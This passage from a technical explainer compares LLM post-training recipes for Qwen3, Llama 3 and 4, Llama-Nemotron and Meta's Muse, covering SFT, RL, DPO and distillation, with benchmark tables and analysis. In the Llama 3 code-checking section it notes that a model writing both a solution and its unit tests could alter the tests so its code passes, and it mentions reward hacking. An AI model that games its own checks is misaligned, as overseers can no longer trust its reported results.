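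### Why the model wrote its own reasoning examples

Alibaba says it used the RL model's own answers to avoid compromising that model's performance. The mathematics of SFT supports this choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. If SFT uses only correct answers that the model itself has just written, the average direction of the first update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\middle|\;y\text{ correct}\right]=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\text{ correct}}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}$$

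The numerator, $\nabla_\theta\,p$, is the direction in which the success rate rises fastest, which is also the direction outcome RL follows. SFT on the model's own correct answers therefore begins as a continuation of RL. If the model already answers a question correctly every time, $p$ is 1 and can't rise, so the average update is zero.

Answers from another model don't have this property. Even if they are all correct, SFT on them pulls the weights towards that model's wording and habits. If Alibaba had reused QwQ-32B's answers at this stage, it would have trained Qwen3 to imitate a model that Qwen3 already outperformed.

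In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for a single question with a right-or-wrong reward. Their ideal teacher is the current model, reweighted towards rewarded answers by the same kind of formula that Moonshot used for k1.5. SFT on that teacher's answers moves the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient. They add that RL probably generalizes better than SFT partly because it changes the model less, and that using a teacher far from the current model would lose this advantage.

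The protection is partial. The result holds for the first update, but the dataset is fixed, so its answers become stale as the model changes. The direct answers also train the same weights, so they could still disturb the reasoning. Alibaba does not report the dataset's size or the proportion of reasoning answers in it, and it published no run that used another model's reasoning at this stage.

### General RL with three kinds of reward

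The last stage trains the model on five groups of tasks. The first covers following the user's instructions, and the second covers keeping to the required format, which includes obeying the mode flags. The third covers the helpfulness and style of open-ended answers. The fourth covers tool use, where the model interacts with a real environment over several turns and learns from the results. The fifth covers special settings, such as answering from retrieved documents without inventing facts.

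Alibaba scored the answers in three ways:

- Rules check what a program can verify, such as the format of an answer. Alibaba says that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking.
- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares an answer with a reference answer. This avoids marking a good answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form.
- A reward model trained on human preferences scores answers when there is no reference.

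DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training because it feared reward hacking. Alibaba gives no step count for general RL and no breakdown of the three rewards, so it is unclear whether Qwen3's training included a similar precaution.

### What the last two stages gained and lost

Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. LiveBench covers a mix of general tasks, Multi-IF tests instruction following in several languages, and BFCL tests tool calls. The three benchmarks marked with an asterisk are Alibaba's own. LengthCtrl tests whether the model can write to a given length, and CounterFactQA tests whether it notices when a question has a false premise.

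| Benchmark | Thinking: after reasoning RL | Thinking: after fusion | Thinking: after general RL | Direct: after fusion | Direct: after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| LiveBench | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
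| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl* | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| CounterFactQA* | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| BFCL v3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| ToolUse* | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

The fourth of Alibaba's own tests, ThinkFollow, measures whether the model switches modes correctly when flags change during a conversation. Its single score for both modes rose from 88.7 after fusion to 98.9 after general RL.

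The ThinkFollow scores show that SFT introduced the switch and RL made it reliable. If the score is a simple success rate, RL reduced mistakes from about one in nine to one in ninety. RL alone would probably have struggled to introduce the switch, because it can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes, and a model that had just been through reasoning RL would rarely leave its reasoning block empty. But Alibaba could have taught both modes before any RL by adding direct answers to the cold start. It reports no such run, so the scores don't show that the second round of SFT had to come after reasoning RL.

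Fusion also improved thinking mode on tasks for which the fusion data had no reasoning examples. The reasoning answers came only from the cold-start questions in mathematics, code, logic and science, yet thinking-mode scores rose by 5.4 points on IF-Eval, 8.0 on LengthCtrl and 10.9 on CounterFactQA. What the model learned from the direct answers seems to have carried over to thinking mode.

General RL then brought larger gains than fusion on most of the general tasks, except LengthCtrl and CounterFactQA. In thinking mode, general RL raised ToolUse by 15.1 points and Multi-IF by 8.4, compared with 7.1 and 3.2 from fusion. Since general RL started from the fused model, these gains may depend on fusion having come first.

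The model got worse at mathematics and code. Over the two stages, its score fell by 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. Alibaba conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skill at hard problems, and says it accepted this to make the model more versatile.

The AIME falls are small enough to need an error estimate, which Alibaba doesn't give. The exam has 30 questions, and Alibaba averaged 64 answers to each, or 1,920 answers in all. If every question had the same success rate of 82%, the standard error of a score would be

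$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{1920}}\approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 1.2 points. That is an upper limit on this kind of error, because the model always solves some questions and never solves others, and such questions add no sampling noise. The fall of 1.9 points after fusion is at least one and a half times the standard error, so it may well be real. The further fall of 0.5 points after general RL is too small to interpret.

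Besides sampling, the choice of questions is a source of error. A fall of 1.9 points on this exam is little more than half a question, and another set of 30 questions might show a larger fall or none. Repeating the training with a different random seed could also change the result. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that developers should report uncertainty estimates that match the way they sampled the answers. Calculating such an estimate here would require Alibaba's results for each question.

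The LiveCodeBench score also fell after both stages, which makes the loss more believable. But the AIME score of the larger flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose slightly, from 85.1% at the end of reasoning RL to 85.7% when finished. Alibaba published no other intermediate scores for that model, so the loss may be specific to the smaller model or to these two benchmarks.

Even if the loss is real, Alibaba's conjecture is only one possible explanation. Training on any fixed set of answers, including answers the model wrote itself, might cause it. Direct answers to mathematics questions might teach the model to reason less carefully even in thinking mode. And the abilities that Alibaba lists for general RL don't include mathematics or competitive programming, so the model may have lost some skill in them because it was no longer training on them. DeepSeek kept reasoning questions in R1's general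 RL, and R1's AIME score did not fall.

A few more runs could have distinguished between these explanations. Alibaba could have fine-tuned the RL model on its own reasoning answers alone. If AIME scores had fallen anyway, the direct answers would not be the cause. It could also have added the 3,995 RL questions to general RL, to see whether more training on them restored the lost points. Finally, it could have run general RL directly on the model from the second stage, to see how much of the improvement in instruction following and tool use required SFT.

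### Why the smaller models skip the four stages

Alibaba trained the other six Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation from the flagships. In the first phase, the small model learns from answers that the teachers wrote in both modes. This gives it basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes. The second phase is on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and learns to match a flagship's probabilities at each token. Its loss has the form

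$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\ \pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, and $D$ a measure of how far apart their predictions are. Alibaba used KL divergence.

Suppose the student has just made an algebra mistake. It gives a 90% chance to a token that continues the calculation and a 10% chance to a token that starts a check. The teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The KL divergence from the student's prediction to the teacher's is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)$, or about 1.15. The update reduces this divergence by making the student more likely to check its work after the mistake. At tokens where the two models agree, the divergence is close to zero.

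On-policy distillation corrects the student at every token, even when all its answers are wrong, whereas GRPO would have scored each answer only as a whole.

Alibaba compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, which had completed the first phase of distillation, and used only math and code questions.

| Measure | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After on-policy distillation |
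|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation beat RL on every benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. On the 2024 AIME, it raised the score by 19.4 points, compared with 12.6 for RL. The gaps are much larger than sampling noise could explain, and they are consistent with DeepSeek's finding that a 32-billion-parameter model learned more from R1's answers than from its own RL.

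The pass@64 results are weaker evidence. Alibaba concludes that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve and that RL did not. But on a 30-question exam, a rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is just one more question solved, as is the rise on the 2025 exam. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so one question could easily switch between solved and unsolved if Alibaba repeated the test.

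The GPU-hours leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which had to go through the full four-stage method first. That compute is easy to justify for Alibaba, which spread it over six smaller models, but a developer that had no teacher and wanted only one small model would have to spend it all on that model. Alibaba also says that distillation needs a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage method, but its published comparison is only with one RL run on mathematics and code. Alibaba doesn't report how carefully it tuned that run.

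The flagships could not take this shortcut because Alibaba had no stronger Qwen model to teach them. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra help, might get around this problem. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a version in which the copy could see a successful solution and feedback from failed tests. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on programming problems for 200 steps, with four random seeds each, using either self-distillation or GRPO. On new problems, GRPO raised the models' scores by 3.7 and 4.9 points, while self-distillation lowered them by 2.5 and 0.5 points, even though the self-distilled models did well on the problems they had trained on.

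They also examined a second version on mathematics, with the student answering directly and the copy running in thinking mode. Most of the reported gain came from transferring thinking-mode behavior to the direct answers, and the reference solution made little difference. Each mode of a fused model can evidently be used to train the other, but this spreads reasoning that RL or a stronger teacher has already produced.

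### Splitting the modes again

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 and split its reasoning and direct-answer modes into separate models three months later. Qwen's code repository lists the July update, Qwen3-2507, as two variants in three sizes. The Instruct variant answers directly, and the Thinking variant reasons first. According to its model card, the largest Thinking model supports only thinking mode.

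The Qwen team, quoted by the cloud company Nebius (2025), said it decided after talking with users to train the two kinds of model separately "so we can get the best quality possible". Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal of the April design. He also found that the new 30-billion-parameter Thinking model was worse than its Instruct counterpart at drawing a pelican on a bicycle, his informal test for new models.

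The team's explanation fits Qwen3-32B's small losses in mathematics and code, but it is a stated motive, not a measurement. The July models also had three more months of development, and the largest Thinking model reasons at greater length than its predecessor, so higher scores would not show how much fusion had reduced performance. To measure that, Alibaba would have needed to train one fused model and two separate ones on the same data, with the same total compute.

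Alibaba kept the modes separate in Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images and video. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) attributes this to the different needs of different applications. The report lists three phases of post-training: SFT on long chains of thought, distillation from stronger models, and RL. No SFT follows RL. In Qwen3, the second round of SFT mainly added direct answers to a reasoning model, so a separately trained Thinking model doesn't need it. However, Qwen3-VL started from Qwen3 models, so it may have inherited some effects of their training.

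Alibaba may since have returned to combined models. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of "hybrid-thinking" models that accept images, gives results in both modes for models in the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7 series. This suggests that each is a single model with a switch but doesn't prove it, because the study also includes Qwen3-VL, whose modes are separate models. The study predates Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

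## Llama 3, Llama 4 and Llama-Nemotron: from repeated sampling rounds to online reinforcement learning

DeepSeek and Alibaba each returned to SFT once, after a stage of reasoning RL. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in 2024 in six rounds that each included SFT but no outcome RL. For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta cut SFT to one light stage and followed it with online RL, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama 3 models on DeepSeek-R1's answers and ran reasoning RL on the largest.

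### One round of Llama 3

Meta's Llama Team described the earlier recipe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each round has six steps:

1. Preferences: human annotators compare answers from two different models and sometimes improve the better one.
2. Reward model: Meta trains a reward model on the comparisons.
3. Rejection sampling: the best current model writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one.
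4. SFT: Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on the chosen answers, along with synthetic examples and a few that people curated.
5. DPO: Meta trains the resulting model on recent pairs of better and worse answers.
6. Averaging: Meta averages the weights of models that it trained with different data or settings. It does this for the reward model, the SFT model and the DPO model.

The annotators held conversations with the models and compared pairs of answers, rating how much better the preferred one was on a four-level scale from marginally to significantly better. Meta discarded comparisons at the two weaker levels when it trained the reward model and ran DPO. About 82% of the comparisons were in general English, 7% in coding, 6% in reasoning and tool use, and 5% in other languages.

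If the reward model ranked every answer the model might write, the best of $K$ sampled answers would fall, on average, at the $K/(K+1)$ quantile, which is about the 91st percentile for 10 answers and the 97th for 30. SFT on these answers moves the model's typical answer towards one of its previous best. Because the method keeps one answer for every prompt, it doesn't favor easy prompts the way keeping every correct answer does. But if all 30 answers to a hard mathematics problem are wrong, the method still keeps one of them for SFT.

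For DPO, Meta added a second term to the usual loss. Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before DPO, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)-0.2\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

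Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1. The first term depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce this term while making both answers less likely. If the log-probability of the better answer falls by 1 and that of the worse answer by 5, the first term drops from 0.69 to 0.51, even though the better answer is 37% as likely as before. The second term, which is the SFT loss on the better answer, penalizes that fall.

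Meta also left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, out of the DPO loss. When these tokens were included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesized that this happened because both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

### How the six rounds feed one another

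After each round, Meta used the new models to generate the next answers for annotators to compare, the next candidates for rejection sampling and much of the next synthetic data. As the models improved, Meta also gave annotators harder prompts, aimed at areas where the models still did badly.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes SFT as training the pre-trained model, which implies that every round restarted from that model, not from the last round's weights. If so, each round passed text and human judgments to the next, much as R1's large SFT stage used text from the model trained with reasoning RL. The reward model was trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches, whose answers were closer to what the current model would write.

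None of Llama 3's six rounds included online RL with outcome rewards. The SFT and DPO datasets stayed fixed within each round, so the model trained on fresh answers only when a new round began, whereas R1-Zero generated new answers at every training step. Llama 3 therefore repeated SFT without alternating it with RL the way R1 and Qwen3 did.

It is hard to say how much the repetition helped, because Meta's account of post-training gives no scores after each round, and each round brought new human data as well as better sampling. A single round that used all the human data would have been a useful comparison.

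### What Llama 3 learned from

Meta gives the following mix for its main SFT dataset. The last column follows from the other two, and matters because the SFT loss covers only the answer and not the prompt:

| Category | Share of examples | Average tokens in final answer | Share of answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.7% | 317 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.2% | 302 | 20.6% |
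| Code | 14.9% | 375 | 18.0% |
| Exam-like questions | 8.1% | 173 | 4.5% |
| Multilingual | 3.0% | 290 | 2.8% |
| Long context | 0.1% | 741 | 0.3% |

Reasoning answers in Llama 3's SFT data averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 6,094 for the mathematics examples in R1's large SFT dataset. Llama 3 learned to show its working, but not to write long chains of thought. General English made up more than half of the answer tokens in Llama 3's data, while general examples made up about 6% of the tokens in R1's dataset.

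Meta chose the small share of long-context examples in SFT through experiments. SFT on short examples alone badly damaged the model's ability to use long documents, which it had gained in pre-training. Adding 0.1% of synthetic long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. DPO needed no long examples. Meta suspects this is because DPO ran for fewer steps than SFT.

Meta saw no gains from rejection sampling on tool use, so it relied on annotators there. They compared or edited individual messages within a conversation, including the model's calls to a search engine or a Python interpreter.

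### Checking code and mathematics

Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for SFT. The two smaller models improved a lot when trained on data from a larger model, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

The mathematics of SFT offers one explanation. For answers that a model has just sampled from itself, with no filter, the average update is

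$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes from different samples cancel out on average, leaving only sampling noise. A correctness filter breaks this balance, which is why SFT on a model's own correct answers can move the model in the same direction as outcome RL. The result holds exactly only for samples from the model being trained, and Meta doesn't describe its experiments in enough detail to show whether they meet this condition.

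Meta's solution was to run the code. For about a million of the synthetic dialogues, it used this process:

1. Llama 3 writes a programming problem inspired by a random snippet of real code, and then a solution.
2. A parser and a linter, which are programs that detect errors without running the code, check the solution.
3. Llama 3 writes unit tests, and the system runs the solution against them.
4. If any check fails, Llama 3 sees the error and tries again.

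Only dialogues that passed every check entered the dataset. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them.

This check was limited because the same model wrote the solution and the tests, so after a failure it could change the tests instead of the code. Meta acknowledges that the process only approximates correctness. DeepSeek and Moonshot later reduced the risk of faulty tests by validating generated tests against submissions they knew to be correct.

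Answers to ordinary coding prompts often mix prose with code fragments that can't run by themselves, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 judge each answer's correctness and style. At first it kept only answers that passed on both, but benchmark scores fell, mainly because this filter removed too many difficult prompts. The same bias towards easy problems affects rejection-sampled SFT whenever the filter can reject every answer to a prompt. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

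In mathematics, Meta sampled several step-by-step solutions to each problem and kept those with the right final answer. It also trained reward models to score individual steps and discarded solutions with faulty reasoning. For harder problems, it combined these models with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on the most promising partial solutions. Some examples mixed written reasoning with Python code, so that running the code could expose mistakes.

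DeepSeek abandoned step-level reward models when it developed R1, but Meta used them for the easier job of filtering Llama 3's training data. If a filter makes an error, one bad example enters a fixed dataset, whereas in RL the model can learn to exploit that error thousands of times. Llama 3's repeated sampling rounds allowed some of this exploitation, but far less than continuous training against the same reward would have.

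### Why Meta preferred DPO to PPO

Meta gives two reasons for using DPO. It says more complex RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. It also tried PPO, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IF-Eval. The paper gives no scores for that comparison and doesn't say how carefully Meta tuned PPO.

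The comparison also doesn't show that outcome RL would have failed on mathematics or code, because Meta tested PPO as a way to match human preferences, presumably with its reward model's scores as the reward. A program that checks answers gives a different kind of reward, one that a model can't easily exploit by changing its style.

The finished 405-billion-parameter model followed instructions well, scoring 88.6% on IF-Eval, but did poorly on competition mathematics. When NVIDIA later tested the model, it scored 20.0% on the 2024 AIME and solved none of the 2025 problems. The base model and the short answers may both have contributed to these low scores, so the scores don't show what six rounds of SFT and DPO can achieve in general.

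### Llama 4: one pass, with online RL in the middle

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company's announcement, introduces two mixture-of-experts models, Scout and Maverick, which accept text and images. It also previews Behemoth, a much larger model still in training at the time, with nearly 2 trillion parameters. Meta replaced the six rounds with three stages:

1. Light SFT on harder examples.
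2. Online RL on text and image prompts of medium to high difficulty.
3. Light DPO to fix remaining problems with the quality of answers.

This arrangement is SFT, then RL, then a short preference stage. Within the RL stage, Meta describes alternating between training the model and using the current model to filter the prompts, keeping only those that were still medium to hard.

Repeating the filter makes sense because difficulty changes as the model improves. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

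$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

With 16 answers per group, nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers when the model's success rate is 50%. About 81% of groups do at a success rate of 90%, and only 28% do at 98%. A problem that was ideal at the start can therefore waste most of the compute spent on it later. Meta doesn't give its group size, so 16 is only an illustration. But it says it removed prompts with zero advantage when training Behemoth, which suggests that it compared answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does.

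For Behemoth's RL, Meta also arranged prompts in order of increasing difficulty, chose hard ones by the current model's pass@k, and mixed several abilities in each batch. It varied the system instructions, the standing directions a model receives before a conversation. Meta calls this crucial for keeping the model's ability to follow instructions during training on reasoning and code. R1-Zero lost some of that ability in a long RL run that used one fixed prompt format.

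### The claim that SFT over-constrains a model

Meta says its main lesson from Llama 4 was that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", restricting exploration during online RL and lowering accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. So it had Llama models label the SFT examples by difficulty and removed more than half of the data as too easy, and 95% for Behemoth.

The mechanism is plausible. After enough SFT, the model may answer a problem in nearly the same way every time, so it may never sample an approach that would have worked better. Similar worries led Alibaba to keep Qwen3's cold start small and DeepSeek to skip SFT for R1-Zero.

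However, Meta published no stage ablation. The announcement gives no scores for a model after SFT or after RL, and no results from a run with the full SFT dataset. Meta also doesn't state how many examples were left after filtering, which RL algorithm and rewards it used, or how long training lasted. It reports a "step change in performance" from RL on harder prompts, but gives no figure.

Even if cutting the data helped, it may have done so for reasons other than exploration. Removing easy examples makes the dataset both smaller and harder, and either change might have raised scores. Meta could have separated the two effects by training one model on the harder half and another on a random half, then running the same RL on both. Any effect on exploration would also show in how varied the model's answers were just before RL.

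The claim about DPO is even harder to interpret, because DPO comes after online RL in Llama 4 and so can't limit exploration during RL. Meta may have tried putting DPO first, as in a Llama 3 round followed by RL, but the announcement describes no such experiment.

Comparing Llama 3.1 405B with Maverick gives weak, indirect evidence about the newer post-training recipe. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information, reproduces the scores from Meta's model card. On MMLU-Pro, the base models scored almost the same, 61.6% for Llama 3.1 and 62.9% for Maverick. After post-training they scored 73.4% and 80.5%, so Maverick gained about 6 points more. The newer recipe may explain part of that difference, but Meta also trained Maverick to imitate Behemoth during pre-training, and the base-model tests included five worked examples in the prompt while the later tests included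 none.

Maverick's best-known result is even weaker evidence about the recipe. Meta reported a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) for an "experimental chat version" of the model, and drew criticism because it had not released that version. Readers can't use the score to judge the three stages because they don't know how that version's training differed. *The Llama 4 Herd* treats the score as a marketing claim and keeps it apart from the model-card results.

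### Llama-Nemotron: learning from R1 first

NVIDIA's account is more useful because it includes scores before and after RL. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) covers three models: Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion). Ultra began as the post-trained Llama 3.1 405B, which had already been through Meta's six rounds. NVIDIA searched for a smaller, faster version of the network, then trained it on another 153 billion tokens to recover lost quality. Super began as Llama 3.3 70B and went through a similar process.

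The SFT dataset has 33 million examples, of which 97% are mathematics or code. About 3.9 million contain reasoning, mostly from DeepSeek-R1. For each mathematics problem, R1 wrote 16 solutions, and NVIDIA removed those that didn't reach the expected answer. If NVIDIA couldn't find a known answer, it used the most common answer among R1's solutions. The remaining examples contain direct answers without reasoning, and a line in the system prompt specifies which kind of answer the model should give. The models could therefore switch modes before any RL, whereas Qwen3 learned this in a second round of SFT.

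NVIDIA's code scores rose steadily as it increased the SFT dataset from 25,000 to 736,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Meta's decision to discard most of its data, because NVIDIA measured scores directly after SFT, while Meta's claim is about scores after the RL that follows.

NVIDIA started RL on Ultra from an earlier SFT checkpoint, even though later ones had higher benchmark scores, because this gave better final results. This is the closest support for Meta's claim from another large developer, although it concerns the amount of SFT on one dataset, not the difficulty of the examples. Like Meta, NVIDIA published no scores for the alternatives. Other researchers have since tested the idea in controlled experiments.

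### Reasoning RL for the largest model only

NVIDIA argues that imitation limits a student model to roughly its teacher's level, and that RL is needed to go further. The limit isn't strict, because filtering removes R1's wrong answers, but the filtered data contains no solutions to problems that R1 always fails.

NVIDIA trained Ultra with GRPO, using 72 questions per step and 16 answers per question. Another Llama model compared each final answer with a reference answer, and a format reward checked that Ultra reasoned only when told to. To avoid easy questions, NVIDIA first had Super answer each question eight times and removed the questions it got right at least 75% of the time.

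NVIDIA used a curriculum for the remaining questions, drawing most of each batch from around a target difficulty that moved from easy to hard during training. It compared this with training without a curriculum, and reports that the curriculum made training more stable and raised accuracy. This comparison is a more direct test of starting with easy problems than the one Moonshot published for Kimi k1.5.

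Even starting from a strong SFT model, RL training took about 140,000 GPU hours on H100s, nearly as many as DeepSeek's whole R1 project took on H800s, a related chip.

NVIDIA says it stopped at distillation with Nano and Super because its resources were limited and its preliminary experiments found that RL gave worse results than distillation on smaller models. It published no scores from those experiments, but the finding agrees with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison and Alibaba's test on Qwen3-8B. RL can still help a small model after distillation, and in Alibaba's test it improved one considerably.

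### Short preference RL at the end

NVIDIA then used RL to train Super and Ultra to follow instructions, for fewer than 120 steps. Each prompt contained one to ten detailed instructions, and a program checked whether the answer followed them. This stage restored instruction-following ability lost during SFT, which had lowered Super's IF-Eval score to 81.9%, compared with 92.1% for the Llama model it came from.

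The last stage used a reward model to improve helpfulness. Super trained with an online form of preference optimization, in two iterations of 500 steps, which raised its ArenaHard score from 69.1% to 88.1%. Ultra trained with GRPO for only 30 steps. Nano instead trained on fixed sets of its own answers, in two rounds of up to 400 steps each.

NVIDIA found that training Super to follow instructions could make it worse at conversation, and vice versa. It tried merging checkpoints with different strengths and chose a merged checkpoint that balanced the two abilities. It didn't merge the other models' checkpoints because the results were mixed.

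None of the three models goes through SFT after RL. DeepSeek and Alibaba used SFT after reasoning RL partly to improve instruction following, while NVIDIA improved it with RL and an automatic checker instead. NVIDIA's method depends on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, so it helps less with tone or judgment.

### What RL added beyond the teacher

The table gives scores in reasoning mode. The final scores include every stage after SFT, so they don't isolate reasoning RL:

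| Benchmark | Nano: SFT | Nano: final | Super: SFT | Super: final | Ultra: SFT | Ultra: final | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.5 | 54.1 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.6* | 47.1* | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
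| LiveCodeBench | not reported | 46.6 | 40.9 | 45.5 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 69.9 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 89.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 88.8 |

\* First 15 of the 30 problems only.

Ultra trailed R1 on all six tests after SFT but led on five of them by the end of training. Most of the leads are too small to be meaningful. The 1-point lead on the 2024 AIME is equivalent to less than a third of one problem, and the lead on LiveCodeBench is 0.4 points. Ultra finished clearly ahead only on GPQA Diamond, by 4.5 points, or about 9 questions out of 198. NVIDIA chose which checkpoints to report partly by their scores on some of the reasoning benchmarks, which tends to inflate the final results.

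Super had no reasoning RL, so its gains suggest how much Ultra might have improved without it. Super's later stages raised its 2025 AIME score by 10.0 points, compared with 12.1 for Ultra. On the 2024 AIME, Super gained 4.2 points and Ultra 6.2. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were 4.6 and 5.7. GPQA is again the exception, with gains of 2.9 points for Super and 9.6 for Ultra.

*Llama-Nemotron* reports that instruction-following RL also improved reasoning scores. Preference training then raised Super's scores on every test NVIDIA used except IF-Eval, although neither the prompts nor the reward model focused on mathematics, code or science. NVIDIA speculates that this training helps a model make better use of what it already knows. Super and Ultra had different amounts of preference training, so subtracting one model's gains from the other's can't give an exact figure for reasoning RL. Still, the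 evidence that RL took Ultra past its teacher comes mainly from science questions, on which NVIDIA also tracked accuracy during the run.

With reasoning turned off, Ultra's GPQA score rose from 46.0% to 56.6% after SFT, but its 2024 AIME score fell from 46.7% to 20.0%. The format reward may have discouraged the model from working through problems at length in this mode. NVIDIA doesn't discuss the drop, and it doesn't report a reasoning-off score from the end of reasoning RL, which would show when the drop happened.

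### What Meta has disclosed about Muse

Meta moved from Llama to a new model family, Muse, in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) discusses RL but doesn't give the order of stages or any details of SFT. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's training data and methods as undisclosed. We therefore can't tell from these sources whether Meta kept Llama 4's three stages.

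The announcement reports that accuracy rose during RL on problems outside the training set. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily, which Meta takes as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing its reasoning. But 16 attempts are too few to rule out the losses that Yue and colleagues found, since their base models overtook the RL versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

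Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalized thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its reasoning again as accuracy rose further. All of this happened under a single objective, whereas Moonshot used a separate RL phase to shorten Kimi k1.5's answers.

Meta has said more about Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on people's own devices. According to a Meta account reprinted by IT-Online, Glimmer learned from Muse Spark's outputs, starting in pre-training. Its post-training combined SFT, on-policy distillation and RL across general, reasoning, coding and agentic tasks. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, also lists SFT on examples of safe behavior and RL that penalizes policy violations while rewarding helpful answers to legitimate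 requests.

The technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a stage of on-policy distillation between SFT and RL, with Muse Spark as the teacher. Meta says this stage consistently improved results after RL compared with going straight from SFT to RL. Alibaba had compared on-policy distillation and RL as alternatives, but Meta's result suggests that a developer can gain from using both.

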